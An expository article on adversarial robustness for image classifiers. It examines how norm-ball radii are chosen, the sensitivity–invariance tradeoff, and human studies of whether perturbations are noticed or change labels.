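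Uniform noise is the most favourable case for L-infinity, though, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* acknowledges that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples. The distance between two existing digits also overstates the safe radius. The image halfway between the 7 and the 9 is less than 0.5 from each in L-infinity. It cannot be both a 7 and a 9, so a radius of 0.5 is too large for at least one of them. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it, and they do not judge which is best.

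### Where the customary radii came from

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tried radii of up to 128/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest changes made the images unrecognisable even to people. Later experiments in the paper stop at 16/255, partly because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. The other reason, that attacks already cause many errors at that size, has nothing to do with an oracle.

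Mądry and colleagues used L-infinity radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, and both became standard. They want the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity and call the L-infinity ball a natural notion of it, but they don't derive either number. The MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already defended a radius of 0.25 for MNIST, arguing that each pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink" and that a moderate shift leaves it clear which. The radius has to stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey.

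Croce and colleagues set the budgets for their rankings at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from the literature, where they say the values were chosen so that the true label "should stay the same". That describes an intention, which can be stated without measuring anything. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still lists 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5 as its "medium" budgets, on scales from 2/255 to 32/255 and from 0.125 to 2.0.

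The smaller ImageNet radius is probably due in part to how hard these networks are to train. *Fast is better than free* (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers for radii of 2/255 and 4/255. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) added 8/255, and its accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 48.9% at 2/255, 33.6% at 4/255 and 13.4% at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 68.4% to 53.0%. People seem unlikely to tolerate only half as much change per pixel in a large photograph as in a small one.

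Researchers also reuse customary radii on images for which nobody chose them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images and repeats the comparison at 8/255 because that radius is common for CIFAR-10. The overall trends are the same at both radii, but this doesn't show whether a doctor would give the altered images the same diagnosis.

Outside images, perception cannot justify the use of a norm. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) notes that a norm then limits the attacker arbitrarily, since nobody looks at a record of network traffic to see whether it seems altered. The paper instead requires altered features, such as packet rates, to stay within the bounds observed in the data for the relevant class.

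### Converting one radius into another

For a change to n pixel values, the norms obey

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le n\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty.$$

A perturbation reaches the upper limits when it changes every value by the full ε. These limits are the largest changes, measured in other norms, that the usual L-infinity balls permit.

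| Data and L-infinity radius | Values per image | Largest L2 change inside | Largest L1 change inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 8.40 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 | 2,361 |

The ImageNet row assumes the usual 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Its per-pixel allowance is half that of CIFAR-10, but its largest L2 change is three and a half times as big because the image has 49 times as many values. An L2 radius therefore means little without the image size. Doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into four doubles the L2 size of the same visible change but leaves its L-infinity size unchanged.

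The two usual CIFAR-10 balls are both labelled "medium", but neither contains the other. A random point in the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.0, so almost the whole ball lies outside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. The L2 ball contains changes of 0.5 to a single value, which is 16 times the L-infinity limit. A guarantee for one ball therefore doesn't imply a guarantee for the other.

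Experiments on MNIST show how much this matters. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network, trained against L-infinity changes, withstood PGD attacks up to an L2 size of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse even people. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found the same defence highly susceptible to L2 and L0 changes. The later result counts for more because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, even if other attacks on it have failed.

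### Two ways for a ball to be wrong

A norm ball can include images that the oracle labels differently from the original. For example, the L0 ball of radius 20 around an image of a 3 used by Tramèr and colleagues includes such images. Tramèr and colleagues show that photographs have the same problem by citing work by Co and colleagues, in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. They also cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, although some researchers have tried to train classifiers that resist every change of that size.

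A ball can also leave out changes that the oracle ignores. Suppose a digit contains a vertical white stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels on its left edge turn black and 20 on its right turn white. Nobody would read the digit differently, but the change has size 1 in L-infinity, 6.3 in L2 and 40 in both L1 and L0. An L-infinity ball large enough to include the shifted image would include every possible image. An L0 ball that included it would have twice the radius needed to turn that 3 into a 5.

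Small rotations have the same effect. To make changes that preserve a digit's label, Tramèr and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 of the 28 pixels, and discarded any result that people read differently. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, found other changes that the ball leaves out. They dropped the 0.3 limit set by a public contest to attack Mądry and colleagues' network, and got adversarial digits with large changes to individual pixels but very little visible distortion.

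Making the ball larger or smaller reduces one error but increases the other. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of L2 size 19. They describe random noise of the same size, spread over the whole picture, as imperceptible. Because the two changes are the same size, every L2 ball around the photograph contains both or neither.

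Döttling and colleagues argue that no single metric captures local edits, shifts and rotations exactly, and ask what happens if the right metric is unknown during training. In a simplified version of their construction, each input contains three copies of its label, each encrypted under a different, very long key. The metric determines which one of the copies an attacker may alter. A small classifier has room for only one key. If the metric is known before training, the classifier can store the key to a copy the attacker can't alter and always answer correctly. If the attacker picks the metric after training, they can pick one that lets them alter the copy the classifier reads. A classifier with all three keys can take a majority vote and remain robust, but it must be three times as large.

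They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that with n keys instead of three, a classifier needs room for at least about half of them. The problem is artificial, and nothing suggests that photographs behave like encrypted messages. But the result proves that even when a classifier of a given size can be made robust under any one of several metrics, a classifier of the same size cannot always be made robust under all of them at once.

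### Sensitivity and invariance, formally

Tramèr and colleagues write $\mathcal{O}$ for the labelling oracle, which outputs ⊥ for inputs that belong to no class. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make the classifier $f$ and the oracle disagree. Their narrower definitions start from an input $x$ that $f$ classifies correctly, so that $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x) = y$.

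A sensitivity adversarial example within radius ε is an input x* with

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x), \qquad \lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

An invariance adversarial example is an input x* with

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The formula for sensitivity omits the oracle's label at x*. It assumes that every change within ε preserves that label, and if the assumption is false, it can count a correct classification as a failure. In the running example, with an L-infinity radius of 0.30, it counts (0.5, 0.3), which the classifier and the oracle both label dark.

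The image (0.58, 0.38), which the classifier labels bright and people label dark, is an invariance adversarial example at any L-infinity radius of 0.22 or more. The definition needs the distance limit because, without it, any dark image that the classifier labels bright would count as an invariance adversarial example for every bright image.

The quantity that separates a safe ball from an unsafe one is the size of the smallest change that gives x another class:

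$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

The two-pixel oracle labels an input "bright" when its pixel values total at least 1, and the total for x is 0.4 above that threshold. Dividing 0.4 by the dual norm of the oracle's weights (1, 1) gives ε*(x). The same formula gave the distance to the classifier's boundary.

| Norm | ε*(x), distance to the oracle's boundary | Distance to the classifier's boundary | Error that appears first as the radius grows |
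|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.20 | 0.25 | invariance |
| L2 | 0.283 | 0.316 | invariance |
| L1 | 0.40 | 0.333 | sensitivity |

The same classifier at the same image is thus too stable under two of the norms and too unstable under the third. L1 allows the whole change to fall on the first pixel, which the classifier overweights. L-infinity spreads the change over both pixels, and the oracle is relatively more responsive to changes of that kind.

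### Why no single radius avoids both errors

A distance that matched the oracle perfectly would solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x and all inputs x₁ and x₂,

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

Every input that shares a class with x has to be closer to x than any input that doesn't. L-infinity distance doesn't meet this condition in the running example. People call (0.45, 0.6) bright, like x, and (0.58, 0.38) dark, but the bright image is 0.35 away from x and the dark one is only 0.22 away.

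If a distance is misaligned at x, then, leaving meaningless inputs aside, some input x₂ from another class lies at distance ε*(x) and some input x₁ from x's class lies further away. Someone has to choose a radius ε for the robustness requirement.

If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains no relabelled input. It also leaves out x₁, so a classifier can meet the requirement and still get x₁ wrong. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, and a classifier that keeps its label throughout the ball must get x₂ wrong. In the running example, a classifier that meets the requirement can be wrong at (0.45, 0.6) if the radius is 0.15, and must be wrong at (0.58, 0.38) if the radius is 0.22. Tramèr and colleagues treat ε = ε*(x) as small enough, which is correct only if no relabelled input lies at exactly that distance.

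A radius that is too large is worse than one that is too small. With a small radius, the classifier may make a mistake at x₁, but it doesn't have to. With a large radius, the requirement forces a mistake at x₂, so even the oracle would fail the requirement. This is a strong reason to choose the smaller radius when in doubt.

An excessive radius can also go unnoticed, because test data may not contain the images that would expose it. Tramèr and colleagues construct a case in which an input has two main features. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign alone determines the oracle's label. The second is 1 or −1 and, in the data, nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on nearly all the data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer, so its measured robustness at radius 0.99 is nearly perfect. But a change of just over 0.5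 to the first feature flips the oracle's label without affecting the classifier, which is then wrong.

### An aligned distance is as hard as the task itself

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere. Their proof shows how to turn either one into the other.

Suppose first that someone has an aligned distance. Take one labelled example of each class, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_C$. To classify a new input x, measure its distance to each example and output the class of the nearest. If the true class of x is y, then $\alpha_y$ shares that class and every other example has a different one. Alignment therefore gives

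$$\mathrm{dist}(x, \alpha_y) < \mathrm{dist}(x, \alpha_j) \quad \text{for every } j \neq y.$$

The nearest example is $\alpha_y$, so the output is correct. For handwritten digits, ten labelled images would be enough to classify every image of a digit correctly. Recognising meaningless inputs as well would take one more example, with ⊥ treated as an eleventh class. The published proof uses infinite sequences of inputs, but this direct argument is sufficient.

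For the other direction, suppose we have a classifier f that agrees with the oracle on every input. Let the distance between two inputs be 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Then any x₁ in the same class as x is at distance 0 from x, and any x₂ in another class is at distance 1. Since x₁ is closer to x than x₂ is, the distance is aligned, which completes the proof.

This isn't a proper distance, because two different images of a 3 are at distance 0. Adding half of ‖x − x′‖, capped at 0.5, fixes this. Different images then have a positive distance, images of the same class are at most 0.5 apart, and images of different classes are more than 1 apart. The new distance is still aligned, so the lemma doesn't depend on different images of the same class being at distance 0.

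### What the lemma leaves possible

Alignment is an extreme demand because it requires every photograph of a cat to be closer to a given cat photograph than any photograph of something else is, whatever the pose, lighting or breed. A ball that contains all the cat photographs and nothing else is a complete neighbourhood, one that contains every input with the same label. Deciding whether an image belongs to it amounts to recognising cats. Requiring robustness over such a neighbourhood would mean requiring perfect accuracy, so the lemma's conclusion isn't surprising.

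Local robustness needs much less, because any radius below ε*(x) gives a ball without relabelled inputs, even under a badly misaligned norm. The lemma therefore rules out a complete neighbourhood but not a cautious one, with a radius below ε*(x). Inside a cautious ball, every change in the classifier's label is a real error, and a classifier that always agrees with the oracle is robust. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, and this is accurate for a cautious ball. Once the radius exceeds ε*(x), robustness is no longer necessary, because the correct classifier changes its label inside the ball.

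The lemma also allows for distances that are better but still imperfect. A distance based on human perception could admit more harmless changes before it admits a relabelled image, which would make it useful even if it isn't aligned.

It is harder to know that a radius is cautious. Finding ε*(x) exactly means finding the nearest image that people would relabel, which again requires the oracle. One relabelled image at distance r proves that ε*(x) is at most r, as the 20-pixel change does for that 3, but failing to find such an image proves little, just as a failed attack doesn't prove a classifier robust. Proving a lower limit requires an argument that covers the whole ball at once, such as the argument that a file cannot store changes below 1/255.

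### Letting the radius vary

A single radius for all inputs has to be small enough for the input closest to the oracle's decision boundary. In the two-pixel task, ε*(x) in L-infinity is 0.50 for the image (1, 1), 0.20 for (0.8, 0.6), 0.10 for (0.6, 0.6) and 0.01 for (0.52, 0.5). A common radius below 0.01 would preserve the oracle's label for all four images, but it would test almost none of the label-preserving changes to (1, 1). A common radius of 0.15 works for the first two images, but the ball around (0.6, 0.6) then includes (0.45, 0.45), which the oracle labels dark.

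The natural solution is a radius r(x) that stays below ε*(x) at each input, so that clear images are tested with larger changes than borderline ones. Setting r(x) requires information about each input, and the training data are an unreliable source because the distances between examples don't determine what people would call the images in between. For example, the oracle's label for (0.8, 0.6) changes just beyond an L-infinity distance of 0.20. If the nearest dark training image is (0.1, 0.1), which is 0.7 away, even half that distance, 0.35, is too large a radius. It is safer to have people try to alter a sample of inputs of each kind enough to change the correct label, and to set r(x) well below the smallest change that succeeds.

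Even the best possible r(x), which keeps relabelled images out of the ball, also keeps out some images whose label people would not change. At (0.8, 0.6), r(x) cannot exceed 0.20, so the ball leaves out (0.45, 0.6), which people call bright and the classifier calls dark. It also leaves out the shifted stroke. The requirement can also cover such changes explicitly, for instance by demanding the same label after any shift of up to one pixel followed by any L-infinity change of up to r(x). This enlarges the neighbourhood without increasing r(x). People need to check the combined changes separately, because a change that is harmless on the original image may not be harmless after the shift.

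## Do people notice changes inside the ball?

Researchers often use a norm ball because it is supposed to contain only changes too small for a person to notice. This is a claim about the detection oracle, and experimenters can test it by showing people altered images. If it is true, people will miss every change inside the ball, whichever pixels it affects, and will notice every change outside a ball of the right size.

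Researchers have often not checked whether people notice changes inside the ball. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that measured attacks with pixel norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

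### One norm and one threshold per image

Psychologists call the smallest change that a person can detect the just noticeable difference. Sen and colleagues used it to turn the usual assumption into a testable hypothesis. It states that a single norm p works for all images, and that each image x₀ has a threshold r(x₀) such that a typical person notices a change exactly when

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p \ge r(x_0).$$

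This version of the assumption is generous because it allows the threshold to differ between images. But for any one image, the threshold must be the same whichever pixels change.

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 299 × 299 pixels and therefore 268,203 colour values. Sen and colleagues altered each photograph in ten directions, meaning fixed patterns of change that a viewer can make stronger or weaker. Eight of the patterns move a chosen set of values by the same number of steps on the scale from 0 to 255, raising dark values and lowering bright ones:

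- one red value at the centre, or one at a random place
- 288 red values scattered at random, or 288 around the animal's eyes
- all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values
- a central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels (288 values again), or one of 101 × 101 pixels
- the whole image

The other two directions came from attacks on a classifier, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM shifts every value by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss.

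The participants were 68 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. They could return to the original at any time, and could give up if they saw no difference after 128 steps. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who submitted outside steps 18 to 22 on any of these checks, leaving 42 participants.

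### A test that needs neither the norm nor the radius

If a change moves s values by a steps each, its size in any norm with p > 0 is

$$\left(s \cdot a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two changes with the same s and the same a therefore have the same size in every such norm. In the two-pixel image, for example, darkening only the first pixel by 0.1 is as large a change as darkening only the second by 0.1. If people noticed one of these changes but not the other, no such norm could describe what they notice, whatever the radius.

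Sen and colleagues found this kind of mismatch on the cat photograph. The 288 red values had to move by a median of 62 steps before participants noticed when they were scattered, but by only 37 steps when they were around the eyes. If position made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. On the panda, 288 scattered red values had to move by 57.5 steps, but 31 steps were enough when the 288 values were the red, green and blue values of 96 pixels.

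In the panda results, participants noticed the FGSM pattern once it had moved the values by about 4 steps, but noticed the pattern that raises dark values and lowers bright ones across the whole image only at 9.5 steps. Each pattern changes practically every value by the same amount, so the second change is more than twice as large as the first in every norm, although both were only just noticeable.

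L0 needs a separate argument because it counts how many values change and ignores how far each one moves. Participants missed small changes to the whole image and noticed larger ones, so whether a change is visible can't depend only on the number of values changed.

The L-infinity threshold also depends on how much of the image changes. On the cat, participants noticed a change to the small rectangle at a median of 35 steps and a change to the large one at 12. A radius of 8/255 is therefore much too small for the small rectangle. In a later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues add that a standard classifier labelled the cat a lynx once the small rectangle had changed by 20 steps. Between 20 and 34 steps, the classifier was wrong and people typically did not notice the change, but a defence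 designed for 8/255 would not cover it. The same radius is too large for the FGSM pattern on the panda, because people noticed that change at 4 steps.

### Which measure came closest

No norm fits exactly, but some fit better than others. In the 2019 paper, Sen and colleagues took all the just noticeable images of one photograph and calculated how much their distances from the original varied under each measure. To make the measures comparable, they divided each distance by the distance from the original to a completely black image. A perfect measure would put all the just noticeable images at the same distance. The distances varied least under the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes. It gives large changes to single values more weight than L2 does, but unlike L-infinity, it counts every change.

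The later version uses a simpler score. For each photograph, it takes the median just noticeable distance in each of the ten directions and divides the largest by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1.

| Measure | Cat | Macaw | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 89.7 | 95.7 | 142.6 |
| 3-norm | 11.2 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| L-infinity | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

The 3-norm is best for the cat and the macaw, and L-infinity is best for the panda. L1 does badly, scoring above 46,000 on all three images. Earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move to turn one image into the other, does about as badly. Structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality, scores above 11,000, and distances between a neural network's internal features score between 355 and 854.

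The very high scores come mostly from comparing a change to one value with a change to all 268,203. They are also somewhat uncertain, because about half the participants never noticed the single-value changes and the table leaves out their answers. When Sen and colleagues included those answers and used the first quartile instead of the median, the 3-norm was again best for the cat and the macaw, and L-infinity was again best for the panda. So L-infinity approximates what people notice better than L1 or L2, but even its thresholds differ by a factor of about 14 between directions.

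Three photographs are too few to settle the ranking of the measures. Participants also knew the image was changing, watched the change grow and could return to the original, which someone who checks images at work usually cannot do. Their thresholds are therefore probably lower than an unsuspecting viewer's would be. This matters less for the main result, because the viewing conditions were the same for all ten directions.

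### Detection rates at the customary radii

Later studies measured how often people notice changes of a fixed L-infinity size. In the largest, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each participant first saw an unaltered image beside one altered by 8/255, then another pair with a change of only 1/255, as a warning that the task could be hard. They then judged 50 images of 224 × 224 pixels, one at a time. These were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

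Participants did poorly on the smallest changes, but they identified most images altered by 4/255 and over 80% of those altered by 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. Their participants had some help, though, because they had seen what the noise looks like, and each bird appeared five times, so they could compare versions from memory.

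Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested changes meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs, an original beside its altered copy, with 30 pairs for each radius. The volunteers had to say which image was altered, choosing "first", "second" or "both images are the same". They were right in 35% of cases at a radius of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

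Xu and colleagues treat a score of 35% as chance for a question with three possible answers, and conclude that changes of 4/255 are indistinguishable in practice. This doesn't follow, because "the same" was always a wrong answer. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, while one who always guessed between the two images would score about 50%. If everyone who saw nothing answered "the same", the volunteers spotted about a third of the changes at 4/255.

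A third study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), found much lower rates. Participants, who knew to look for changes, labelled 50 images as altered or clean. Half of the images were altered, and participants flagged 27.4% of these at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

| Study | What viewers saw | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | single bird photographs, after examples of the noise | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
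| Xu and colleagues | faces, beside the original | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | single images, half of them altered | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

At 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, the rates range from about a quarter to more than four fifths. None of the three studies used CIFAR-10 images, but their results don't support calling changes of this size imperceptible in general. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of images altered at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, explicitly avoids calling its changes imperceptible.

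### A panel that chose the radius

In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) had experts set the radius for classifiers that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The images are grey and only 40 × 50 pixels, and no customary radii exist for them. Kamal and colleagues therefore printed and scanned altered bubbles at six strengths for each kind of attack, and six US election security experts picked the strength they considered undetectable. The most common choices were 16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and a single pixel for L0.

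The individual choices varied widely, partly because each expert judged attacks on four different classifiers. For L-infinity they ranged from 4/255 to 32/255, and only 10 of the 24 choices were 16/255. For attacks on one classifier, CaiT, no expert accepted more than 8/255 in L-infinity or 4 in L1. Kamal and colleagues nevertheless used 16/255 and 20 for all four classifiers, so the CaiT attacks at these levels were detectable by the experts' judgement.

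Asking a panel is quick and uses the knowledge of people who know how officials and voters handle ballots. But the experts saw a series of increasingly strong changes and estimated what others would miss. A blind test, with altered and unaltered bubbles in random order, would have measured whether people actually miss the changes.

### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from the attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also compared four attack methods, all with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each method, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Changes with the same limit can therefore differ greatly in visibility, although these figures aren't detection rates,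 because everyone had to pick half of the images. For changes confined to a small patch, *IAP* (2025) reports that 28 viewers with a background in machine learning detected 94.5% of the patches made by one method and 4.2% of those made by another.

Whether people notice a change also depends on how they compare the images. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) points out that viewers must rely on short-term memory when two images appear one after the other with a grey screen in between, and must move their eyes rapidly back and forth when the images are side by side. If the two images alternate in the same place, the differences flicker. In a preliminary comparison, *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) found this flicker test about twice as sensitive as side-by-side viewing. A person who sees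 a single image without the original cannot make any of these comparisons.

Resolution affects how large each altered pixel looks. When an MNIST digit is enlarged to 256 × 256 screen pixels, each image pixel becomes a block about nine screen pixels wide, so noise that changes from one image pixel to the next looks like a coarse pattern. On a high-resolution face photograph, the same noise looks like fine grain. Printing can hide faint noise or add more, so a visibility threshold measured on a screen may not hold on paper.

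Finally, warnings and examples make people more suspicious, so they catch more changes but can also raise more false alarms. A viewer who calls every image altered has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate is only informative together with the false alarm rate on unaltered images. The studies differ in all these respects at once, so their results don't show how much each one contributes.

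### Measuring a threshold for one's own images

Anyone who wants to justify a radius by what people notice should test this with their own images. The right test depends on what "notice" means. If users should not notice a change in ordinary use, the test should show single images at their normal size, without the original. If nobody should be able to notice the change even under close inspection, a flicker test is more suitable. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes a standard version, ISO/IEC 29170-2, in which the viewer sees the original beside an image that alternates between the original and the altered copy, and has to say which one does not flicker. In any test, the enlargement should be the same for everyone. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows MNIST and CIFAR-10 images at 256 × 256 screen pixels, enlarged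 without smoothing so that the software doesn't blur the changes.

The directions of change should differ in ways that the norm ignores. A reasonable set would include changes to scattered values, a compact patch, the most important part of the object, and the whole image, along with at least two attacks on the classifier. Each direction should be tested at several strengths, from one that nobody should notice to one that everybody should. Adaptive methods such as QUEST+ reduce the number of trials by using earlier answers to choose each new strength.

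A same-or-different task avoids the scoring problem in the face study. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022), participants saw two images for a tenth of a second each, with a short grey gap between them, and reported whether they were completely identical. The trials were balanced so that guessing would give 50% correct. If a share d of viewers see the change and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is

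$$c = d + \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = 2c - 1.$$

A score of 75% therefore means that about half the viewers really saw the change, and the strength of change that produces this score is a natural threshold. A "cannot tell" button can also help separate seeing from guessing, but the analysis must then count those answers separately rather than as errors.

A change too small for people to detect can still affect their judgements. Google DeepMind (2024) showed participants two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither looked anything like one. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, but they favoured the image altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps.

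Attention checks should include some pairs that are obviously different. The 2022 study included one in every ten trials. Identical pairs are just as important, since they reveal viewers who always answer "different". *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for testing attacks that aren't limited by a norm, also includes checks of colour vision and of whether participants have understood the task, and uses a job advertisement worded to avoid priming them. Researchers should fix the rule for excluding people before the test begins. Sen and colleagues excluded 38% of their participants under such a rule, and at that rate a team has to recruit about 160 people to get 100 usable viewers.

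The number of viewers needed depends on the precision required. With n independent viewers, the 95% margin of error on a detection rate is at most about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 viewers and 5 for 400. If no viewer notices a change, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 7% for 42 viewers. Collecting many answers from one person does not remove the need for more people, and a study with only three photographs needs more of them however many people take part.

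A study that finds no difference also doesn't prove that a change is imperceptible, because a small or careless study will often miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore set a tolerance in advance. Participants rate how modified each image looks, and an attack counts as imperceptible only if the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by no more than 0.2. They tested six attacks on 346 people, and none met this standard.

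A study should report the threshold for each direction with its margin of error, the false-alarm rate, the image size and enlargement, the viewing method, what participants knew, and how many people the checks excluded. If a viewer never notices a change, the study should record their threshold as "above the largest strength tested", because leaving them out makes the overall threshold look lower than it is.

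The radius has to be below the lowest threshold found in any direction to keep noticeable changes out of the ball. If the threshold is the level that half the viewers notice, the radius has to be well below it. On the cat photograph, the large rectangle alone would require an L-infinity radius below 12/255, although most people would miss changes to the small rectangle up to nearly three times that size.

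## Do images inside the ball keep their label?

People can notice a change to an image and still say that it shows the same thing. The usual robustness requirement allows such changes, because it rests only on the assumption that every image in the ball keeps its true label. Experimenters test this assumption by showing altered images to people who haven't seen the originals and asking what each image shows. If people name another class, the ball is too large.

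Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran this test on 399 people in the United States, with a separate study for each of three norms. In each study, one group labelled unaltered images, another labelled images altered to fool a network, and a third labelled images altered to fool both the network and people. Each participant saw 25 images, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

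The L0 study used MNIST digits. An existing attack produced the images meant to fool only the network, and a team member edited 75 digits by hand to fool people as well. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 photographs and an automatic search that kept structural similarity to the original high for one group of images and low for the other. Within each study, the two kinds of alteration were about the same size.

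| Norm and data | Size of change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to fool the network | Correct, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. The hand edits changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, and the majority vote was wrong on all 75 digits. Participants were nearly as confident about these digits (4.19) as about the unaltered ones, so they were seeing a different digit rather than struggling to read a damaged one.

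The photographs are harder to interpret. Average confidence fell to about 3, and participants could not answer "none of these", so some images may have lost their old label without gaining a new one. The changes were also large. An L2 size of 6 is twelve times the customary CIFAR-10 radius, and an L-infinity size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might be safe.

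### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested MNIST at the L-infinity radii already used to train and certify networks. Their program took a test digit and looked for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit towards that training digit within the permitted radius. For L0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and changed only some clusters, to keep the number of changed pixels low. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

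Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the test. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

| Limit | Successful, automatic | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
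| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is therefore too large for at least about a quarter of the digits. At 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program. At that radius, a black pixel can brighten to 0.4 and a white one can darken to 0.6, so a new stroke can be two thirds as bright as the remains of the old ones.

Robust networks did badly on the images that people had relabelled. On the automatic L-infinity examples at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. Its training rewards keeping the old label throughout the ball. On the L0 examples, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, and the five defended networks 27% to 58% of the time.

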